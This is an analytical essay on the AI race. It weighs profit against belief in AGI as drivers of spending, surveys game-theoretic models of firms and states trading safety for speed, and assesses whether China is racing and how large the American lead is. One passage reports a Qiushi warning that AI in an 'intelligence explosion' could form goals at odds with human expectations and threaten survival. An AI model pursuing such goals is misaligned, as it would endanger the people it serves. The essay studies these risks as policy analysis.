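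In January 2025, planned spending on AI far exceeded revenue. Trump was backing Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project (CIO Dive), when OpenAI's latest annual revenue figure was $6 billion. Ordinary rivalry can explain some of that gap, because established companies also spend to protect the business they already have. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Google would lose its main source of income if chatbots replaced search engines, which was a reason to invest whether or not it believed in superintelligence. Investment booms typically involve spending far ahead of sales. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent wildly on fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to explode, and many of them went bankrupt.

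### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, provides a theory to support this view. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

Their argument depends on the gap between what a model can do and how the economy uses it. Researchers first improve a method, then companies build products with it, and then other organisations change their work to use the products, often under regulations that slow them down. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions, so the score was weak evidence that it could practise law. If each stage takes years, no single breakthrough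 will let its developer dominate the world, and a lead of a few months gives little advantage.

On this account, races between companies are a familiar problem. Nineteenth-century steamboat operators and meatpackers also neglected safety to beat their competitors, and they stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any AI arms races to be confined to particular sectors and want sector-specific rules. They leave out military AI, however, so the theory covers commercial competition much better than rivalry between states.

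The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives a reason for weak regulation that involves neither AGI nor China. According to the essay, people who see AI as normal and people who don't both support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but the federal government has still not taken concrete action on these. It attributes this inaction to decades of accumulating procedures and veto points in American government, which suggests that the race argument doesn't explain every missing law.

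But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think belief is harmless. They worry that people who regard AI as abnormal will demand "extraordinary" interventions, such as licences for new models, which restrict companies before anyone has shown harm and may bypass the legislature through emergency powers. In the 1990s the American government put export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing his, and later had to back down. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient by strengthening the computer security of hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. So they think treating AI as an exceptional danger can weaken democratic oversight by strengthening the executive, rather than by removing rules.

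The AI Futures Project disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. The revenue figures weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow spread. Businesses are buying AI much faster than a comparison with technologies that took decades to spread would suggest, even if many have not yet reorganised their work around it. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research is also hard to reconcile with strict limits on progress.

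Even if AI turns out to be a normal technology, executives who think otherwise can still race. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is about what AI will do, but explaining the race also requires accounting for what the people in charge expect.

### Where belief moves money

Some of the investment is very hard to explain by expected sales. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI central to the industry's pitch to investors, and cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report on Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The company was already worth $30 billion, although it had nothing on sale and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Some investors may have hoped that a larger company would buy it for its researchers, but that doesn't explain why the researchers were worth so much.

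In September 2025, Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to build for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three. In 2018 he had used the race with China to defend an existing product, but by 2025, if he meant what he said, the expected date of superintelligence was affecting how fast he built data centres.

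OpenAI's founders thought AI might be the most powerful and most dangerous invention in history, as The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* recounts, so they set up a nonprofit whose board had to put humanity's safety before the company's success. Its 2018 charter promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Ordinary companies don't make such promises, but this one commits OpenAI to little, since OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful and close enough. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm because donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted.

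The history of the technology is the best evidence that belief in AGI mattered. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. As Arbel and Tokson recount, OpenAI then used the design to overtake Google. Google had more money, more researchers and an enormous business to protect, but OpenAI, a small laboratory whose founders wanted to build AGI, moved faster. Once ChatGPT had shown that the product would sell, Google had ample commercial reason to follow. Belief in AGI probably started the race earlier than profit would have, though profit could now keep it going without that belief.

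### Telling the two causes apart

How a company divides its computing power when chips are scarce would help show whether profit or an expectation of AGI drives it. A company that wants profit should favour paying customers and the research that next year's products need, while one that expects AGI should put more into automating its own research than those products could justify. Outsiders can't check this, because companies publish little about how they use their chips.

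A sudden change in expectations about AGI, with sales unchanged, would also help test whether profit explains the race. GPT-5's launch nearly provided that test. Krishnan concluded that AGI was not imminent, and the largest technology companies then planned much higher spending for 2026. This would support the profit explanation if the people building the models had also changed their minds, but they had not. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that powerful AI was still on track for the end of 2026.

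Financial markets offer another possible test of what motivates the spending. A forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, claims that stock market investors don't expect AGI within five years. If so, most shareholders are funding data centres in the hope of ordinary profits. But shareholders don't set the budgets, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so his beliefs can affect its spending more than other investors' beliefs do.

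Profit explains the companies' changing views on regulation better than belief in near-term AGI does. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says the companies spent 2023 insisting that they were "pro-regulation" and changed their message as political power shifted. Many forecasts of AGI moved closer during those years, so if belief had been driving the companies' support for rules, that support should have grown. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in September 2026 is evidence against the profit explanation, though it followed the attack on Hugging Face, which would make any business more interested in regulation.

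The White House was once the clearest example of making the race argument without believing that AGI is near. The example has been less clear since September 2026, when the government made "super intelligence" its official term for AI in general. An official who uses the term may be making a prediction or only following official usage. The White House's policy on chip sales to China is better evidence of whether it expects AGI soon than the words it uses.

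## Whether expecting AGI soon makes rivals trade safety for speed: models and experiments

Researchers can't run an experiment on the AI industry to see whether companies would test their products for longer if their executives expected AGI in 2060, but in a mathematical model they can change one expectation and hold everything else fixed. Most models of AI races assume that rivals act in their own interest and understand their situation perfectly. The models reach different conclusions about whether such rivals would race, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens to the loser.

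### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that several later papers cite. A number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe them:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between zero and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
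- Enmity, e, is how bad a rival's success would be. At 0 it is as good as one's own success, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if its safety level s is too high, the second team can overtake it. If the second team holds back, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from doing so. It holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s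 = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 0.5, the leader can't stay at 0.8, because the second team would get 0.4 by holding back and almost 0.6 by overtaking. The leader cuts its safety to 0.4, which keeps the second team from overtaking but raises the chance of disaster to 60%. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in both cases.

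Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when capabilities are random. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

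In every row of the table, five teams create more risk than two at the same level of enmity. But extra teams can lower the risk in a case the table doesn't show, where skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their rivals' progress or even their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. A team that knows nothing gains only a small extra chance of winning by cutting safety, and it takes on extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway.

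Because the score is capability minus safety, the model assumes that more caution makes a team slower. It therefore can't be evidence that this trade-off exists in real laboratories, although *Against racing to AGI* cites it, along with other work, to support the assumption that racing means sacrificing safety. Armstrong and colleagues do explain what makes the sacrifice larger or smaller.

### What a belief about AGI would change

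This model has no variable for time, so teams choose the same level of safety whether they expect AGI in two years or twenty, unless the expected date changes a variable that the model does include.

The obvious candidate is enmity, e. It is low for an executive who thinks a rival with AGI would only sell more software, and high for one who thinks the rival would dominate the world permanently. The second step in the critics' argument, from expecting AGI to believing that being second is ruinous, is therefore a rise in e, which has a large effect in the worked example.

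But enmity is a ratio, which is easy to miss because the paper fixes success at 1 and disaster at 0. It is the gap in value between a team's own success and a rival's, divided by the gap between its own success and a disaster. Suppose teams value their own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so enmity is 0.5. If they come to believe that a disaster would mean human extinction rather than a ruined product, and so value it at −100, the first gap stays at 50 but the second grows from 100 to 200, and enmity falls to 0.25. In the worked example, this raises the leader's safety from 0.4 back to 0.8.

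A belief in AGI can therefore make people more willing to trade safety for speed if they accept the dominance doctrine, which makes them more afraid of the rival, or less willing if they accept the extinction doctrine, which makes them more afraid of the AI. Many people in this debate hold some of both, and the model doesn't show which fear is stronger in a given company or ministry.

A near date might also matter through its effect on μ, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Skipping a three-month test helps much more in a one-year race than in a ten-year race. Cutting corners therefore counts for more relative to skill when the finish is close, which means a lower μ and a higher risk.

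### When the prize is near

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, include the length of the race in their model. Teams need a certain number of rounds of development to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, which brings a large prize, and they earn a smaller income each round from their existing products. Careless teams move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and an inspector may catch them. Teams copy successful strategies, so these spread over many races.

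The outcome depends on how the prize divided by the number of rounds compares with the ordinary income per round. In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000 and the ordinary income is 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so ordinary income hardly counts. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 a round, so hardly any team should care about it. With a 60% risk of a setback, careless teams take over when the race is short, while careful ones prevail when it is long.

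This model comes closest of these to the critics' claim, because in it, bringing AGI closer is enough to make careful teams careless.

For short races, the authors also work out when this is a problem. Let k be how many times faster a careless team moves and p its risk of a setback. Two careless teams reach the prize k times sooner than two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so carelessness leaves both worse off when k(1 − p) is less than 1. A careless team that meets a careful one does better still, since it takes the whole prize instead of half. Because of this temptation, careful behaviour spreads only when 3k(1 − p) is less than 1. If careless teams are one and a half times as fast, there are three zones:

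- Above a risk of 78%, teams are careful without a regulator.
- Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would be better off careful, but they become careless.
- Below 33%, carelessness pays for the teams as a group.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in the middle zone, does nothing in the top one and may do harm in the bottom one. For long races with a low risk, they recommend less monitoring. These conclusions depend on counting only the racers' welfare, and the worst that can happen to a racer is losing its gains. A regulator who also counted bystanders, or who thought a disaster might kill people, would step in far below 33%. With more than two teams, the middle zone also grows, because a single careless team can win, and the zone in which teams are careful without prompting disappears.

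Growing sales could partly offset the effect of a nearer date for AGI, a possibility that critics of AGI belief don't discuss. In Han and colleagues' model, higher income per round has the same effect as a more distant prize, and AI companies earn vastly more from their products now than when the paper was written. A company with tens of billions in revenue has something to lose from a scandal next month, even if it expects AGI in two years.

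Everyone in the model knows the true length of the race. A team that wrongly believed the finish was near would presumably behave like a team that correctly believed it, which is what critics of AGI hype fear. Han and colleagues mention that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly affect the race, but leave this to future work.

### Leaders and laggards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer when capabilities are public. Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning when he argued that the United States should race far enough ahead to be able to slow down. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a less reassuring result.

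In this model, two rival states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster hurts both states. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is reasonably capable, it deploys its most powerful version before it understands the risks, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can be more cautious, and the danger to both states falls. If the enmity is only moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up.

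The two models disagree because they give the weaker side different options. In Armstrong's version with public information, the better team always wins, so a team that is far behind can do nothing to win. In the other model, a state that is behind might still reach AGI first by taking a risk. If ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap is right, China's position is probably closer to the second model. An American lead might then be more dangerous than a tie if it is large enough to make China desperate but small enough that China still has hope of winning.

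Making the technology safer can also backfire. In a hypothetical example, a state's most powerful system carries a 25% risk of disaster, so the state deploys a weaker one with a 5% risk. Researchers then cut the larger risk to 15%. If the state finds that acceptable and deploys the powerful system, the research has tripled the danger. This matters for Rendall and colleagues' proposal that rivals share alignment research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that sharing is most likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter enemies would deploy their riskiest systems anyway, and most likely to backfire between rivals who have been holding back. In this model, greater enmity either increases the danger or makes no difference.

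In a companion paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the two sides could make a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides prefer it to a race. But when the rewards of coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Believing that AGI brings lasting dominance makes those rewards look as high as possible, so on this account the belief makes agreement harder even between governments that want one.

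### Racing at a loss

In the earlier example, fear of disaster lowered the risk because it made the teams more careful. Fear may reduce the risk much less if a team thinks the disaster will happen whether or not it takes part.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of "doom" rises. In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only below a critical market size, but they still race above that size, where the expected value is negative.

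The reason, as Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it races. In an invented example, three firms race with a 30% chance of catastrophe, which each values at −300. If there is no catastrophe, each has an equal chance of a prize worth 100. Racing is then worth about 23 − 90 = −67 to each firm. If one firm drops out and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 25%, that firm's expected value is −75. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but no firm gains by dropping out on its own. If its departure cut the risk to 20%, dropping out would be worth −60 and the firm would leave. The argument therefore depends on each firm making only a small difference to the total danger, which is more plausible for the fifth-largest laboratory than for the leader.

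This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about extinction while spending billions on the technology. He might also ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone frees his company from a race it would rather not be in. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point, saying that companies' calls for industry-wide rules may be partly self-interested. If he is right, belief in AGI produces both the race and the demand for rules.

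Some of the paper's policy results are awkward for people who worry about both democracy and safety. Consolidation can reduce the risk of doom, and where there are few firms, giving each of them more resources may make them safer, because they can pay for both speed and precautions. But this would put the technology in fewer hands, and the power those companies would have over everyone else is a separate problem. The authors also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, which would at least answer to a government.

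*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy as early as they can, even though they expect to end up worse off, and the size of the catastrophic risk has no effect on their decision. The result follows from the assumption that coming second means "certain doom", so any chance of surviving as the winner is better than none. In Armstrong's terms, enmity is at its maximum. A leader who believed that losing to China or the United States meant certain doom would take almost any risk. Evidence about what happens to the country that comes second might change that leader's mind, but evidence about how dangerous AI is would not.

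### When rivals can stop together

The result is very different if a firm can stop developing at any time and keep selling what it has already built, as in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In this model, two firms earn more as their technology advances, but further development carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A little more development is worthwhile to a firm if it raises profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, a firm might accept a 1% risk for 3% more profit. Later, when the same step would bring 1% more profit at a 2% risk, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

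At that point the firms face a coordination problem they can solve. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. The race then ends, though possibly at a later point than where a firm without competitors would have stopped.

This counts against the critics' claim, since greater danger makes mutual restraint attractive. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as a sign that the firms are in this position. It is weak evidence, because an executive risks nothing by making a promise that depends on a condition nobody expects to be met.

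Their good outcome also requires quick detection and trust, which AI companies may lack. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, stopping alone achieves nothing, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, both disaster and an immediate stop are possible. At that level, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

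Transparency is mostly good in Fudenberg and Koh's model and mostly bad in *Racing to the Precipice* because it reveals different things in each. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are, which gives them a reason to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. An inspection scheme that reported only whether a laboratory had stopped would seem to get most of the benefit, though inspectors might find it hard to check this without learning how far the laboratory had got.

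When firms can adjust their speed, how far they have already gone may also matter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance while safety research catches up at its own steady pace. Firms that are level with each other pause if they are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. This is probably because the danger in the model grows more slowly the further they go, so the next step adds little to the risk they already face. If AI development works this way, a pause is much easier to agree on early, and warnings are well timed if they come before they seem necessary.

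*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But firms may also gain by waiting to learn from a rival's mistakes, in which case too few enter the market. This incentive to wait fits ordinary AI products better than a race to AGI, where people who believe in a decisive lead expect no second chance.

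### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

None of these papers estimates how much faster companies develop AI because they are racing. Gan (2026) tries to in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using an example by the AI Futures Project in which three laboratories go from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule, chosen in their joint interest, on how much computing power each may spend on making AI more capable, they take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

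Gan gives two reasons for the difference. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each considers only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. Removing the competition for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in risk. The share of the gap due to this competition depends on which cause is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders. That average falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

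These figures are less of a finding than they seem, because Gan assumes the speed of the race, with laboratories putting half their computing power into research. At that pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and neglect of shared danger alone would lead a laboratory to turn down an extra month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the contest between laboratories, and sets the contest's strength at whatever value makes them race at the assumed pace.

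Laboratories may also hurry because they don't believe in the danger. In the model, when the risk at full speed is below about 12%, laboratories go faster than the assumed pace however weak or strong the competition is. An executive who thinks the risk is 5% may hurry even without a rival. Hurrying could therefore come from fear of losing or from confidence that nothing will go wrong, and these call for different remedies.

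The results about rules are more useful because they compare policies within the same example. Raising the share of computing power that every laboratory spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54% if the race continues. Gan sees the same problem in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so each signatory still gains as much as before from going faster.

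A laboratory that slows down alone does some good, because its rivals also slow partly, but it achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a credible commitment by one firm leads others to slow. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow all three laboratories to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. As Gan acknowledges, it would also give the discoveries to foreign competitors, and anyone who thinks the real race is with China will consider that a decisive objection.

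### Games with people

The rivals in these models mostly agree about the odds and calculate correctly, whereas real officials and executives argue about them, misread one another and get tired. One way to study this is to have people play their roles.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI, developed by Shahar Avin of Cambridge and colleagues. Teams representing governments and technology companies decide over several rounds which technologies and policies to pursue, and facilitators rule on the results. In 2024 the facilitators published lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the game, and good outcomes usually needed cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Theft of technology and sudden crises could change the course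 of a game.

This fits the trust dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma, since players did try to cooperate. But the evidence is weak, because the lessons come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the same people wrote the rules about what AI could do and how much of an advantage speed gave. Players also know that the catastrophe is imaginary and that the game will be over by evening, which may make them bolder than a real minister. But it is also easier for them to make peace, because they can do it face to face and don't have a minister's years of mistrust or electorate to consider.

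Laboratory experiments on coordination are better controlled but less directly related to AI. In a 1990 study, John Van Huyck and colleagues had students repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned most if the whole group chose 7, but a student who chose 7 earned very little if anyone else chose 1, and would have done better by choosing 1 as well. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there. Most pairs who kept playing together reached 7. If choosing a high number is like holding back in an AI race, the number of competitors matters even when they all want the same outcome, and two governments have a better chance of holding back together than a dozen companies. But the students were playing for small sums, and none could gain by choosing a lower number than everyone else, whereas a company might gain by racing while its rivals held back.

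Neither kind of game isolates the effect of believing that AGI is near, which is the belief critics blame. All players of Intelligence Rising play in a world where transformative AI may be coming, so there is no comparison group that thinks it is far away. A direct test would give two groups the same game, tell one that AGI is three years away and the other that it is thirty, and count the safety measures each group drops. It could also vary what happens to the loser, since in the models this often matters more than the date. Even then, the test would show how people respond during an afternoon to a date they are given, whereas executives choose their own forecasts and may choose ones that suit them.

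## Whether China is racing to build AGI

If the race argument is about AGI and China isn't racing to build it, the United States is giving up rules to outpace a competitor that isn't racing. The mistaken belief that China is racing could still become true if American talk of a race pushes China into one.

"China" can mean the Communist Party leadership, which sets national policy, or the companies that build the models. The evidence suggests a different answer for each.

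### What the government wants

The government's main AI plan is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. Transformer points out that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. Its targets are also about use, with AI agents and smart devices supposed to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarises a Foreign Policy article, says it is unclear what these percentages measure.

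The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". If the government were in a hurry to build AGI, it would probably have chosen a path already. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people, so official references to it are hard to interpret. In May 2023, for example, the city of Beijing published measures to promote "general AI" that were largely about large language models and the chips and data needed to train them. Counting mentions of the phrase will therefore overestimate official interest in AGI as Silicon Valley understands it.

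The government's actions are better evidence than its wording. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. In the summer of 2026 the industry ministry promised to coordinate and monitor computing power more closely, but also to make it easier for small and medium-sized businesses to use, according to CCTV News' *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026). Spreading computing power among small firms is nearly the opposite of concentrating it in one project.

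China also encourages its companies to release models openly, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in The Wire China. A government that thought it was close to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let companies publish the designs. In the same 2025 article, they reported that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to achieve it.

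Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building up its own chip industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected AGI in two or three years would presumably buy the best chips it could get and pursue self-reliance later. However, Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, since his own government had approved them.

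All this is good evidence that Beijing has not started a state project to reach AGI first. But by most of the same measures, the American government has not started one either. Its AI Action Plan sets no deadline for AGI, and no agency has gathered the country's chips in one place. The Americans who are racing to AGI work for companies, so a fair comparison must include Chinese companies.

### What the companies want

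The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

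The same post describes Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AGI but not superintelligence. If that impression is right, they may be racing in a weaker sense than their American rivals, because the dominance doctrine depends on superintelligence following AGI.

Chinese companies also have much less money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Chinese state-backed "guidance funds" also invest in AI companies, and totals for private investment generally leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Goldman Sachs expected five big American companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects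 in 2026, roughly seven and a half times the $102 billion or so it expected from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

Even the $102 billion estimate may be too low. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, is raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, up 176% from a year earlier. At those rates, these two companies alone would account for nearly all of the $102 billion. Alibaba is also selling HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI infrastructure.

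The spending doesn't show what the companies are racing for. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", which it lists as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Some of ByteDance's money must go to running its chatbot, Doubao, whose daily use nearly tripled in six months. Low spending doesn't prove low ambition either, because export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many of the chips they might want.

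William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued for years that the Chinese state backs AGI research by routes other than ever larger language models. In a 2025 report, they and Daniel Chou described state-supported work in Wuhan on embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also thinks AGI must be embodied, according to Transformer. The industry ministry has promised to support brain-inspired AI and "world models", which predict how their surroundings will behave (Pogled.info's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*). If AGI comes by one of these routes, the lack of a giant government data centre is weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it. So far, though, the Chinese models closest to the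 frontier are large language models built by companies.

Public documents would not reveal a secret project. The American public learned of the Manhattan Project only when the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima. An AGI project would be harder to hide if it needed huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. But the Chinese state could also take over a company's data centres at short notice, and there would be no sign of this in policy papers beforehand.

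### Signs of change in late 2026

Most of what Beijing published in the second half of 2026 continued its existing policy. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that in October the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines calling for wider use of AI, faster breakthroughs in critical technologies and less speculative or duplicated investment. The call for less duplication contrasts with the Manhattan Project, which paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because there wasn't time to find out first which would work. Another policy text, reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中辦、國辦：全面實施「人工智能+」行動，推動人工智能全方位賦能千行百業* (2026), puts companies in charge of most state research projects that have a clear industrial use.

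In November the state planning agency said practical applications would lead technical innovation, with priority for dangerous and dirty work such as mining and disaster relief (Xinhua, *十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动*, 2026). It also promised to monitor the risk of AI replacing workers (ITHome, *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*). In early December nine ministries announced a plan for AI agents that would help run cities by 2030 (CCTV, *9部门联合部署“人工智能+城市治理”行动 “城市治理智能体”要来了*, 2026).

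The clearest change came on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down, but it suggests that the idea of superintelligence has reached the Party's leading publications.

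Even if China isn't racing to build AGI, it may refuse to stop developing AI. After Amodei proposed that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allowed, China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, sums up Beijing's attitude this way: if the Americans are worried about their own monsters, they should put the brakes on them.

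This attitude matters more to the race argument than China's motives do, because a Chinese company that overtook its American rivals while pursuing customers rather than AGI would still be ahead. On present evidence, Beijing is probably not trying to reach AGI first, but China will probably keep advancing if America slows. How much that should worry an American regulator depends on the size of the American lead.

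### How far ahead the United States is

Stanford's AI Index reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

The percentage is almost meaningless because Arena's scale, like a chess rating, has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though no model had changed. The 39-point gap is more informative because it implies that voters will prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That advantage is small, but Arena's ratings measure which answers people like, and a model can please voters without being able to do weeks of research. The narrowing from nine percent to two that Abiri cites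 comes from the same kind of rating.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and calculates how long Chinese models take to match the best American ones. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. In October 2025 it put the average lag for open-weight models at only about three months. Most of the leading open models are now Chinese, but that average also includes American ones such as Meta's Llama, so it doesn't measure China's lag alone. Both figures cover only released models and don't reflect how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

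The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used Epoch's scores to estimate an American lead of about 6.5 months, which would be about 13 months without distillation. These figures are nearly the same as ChinaTalk's, but the two estimates are probably not independent. According to Heffernan, the 13-month figure follows from American developers having about 16 times as much computing power for training.

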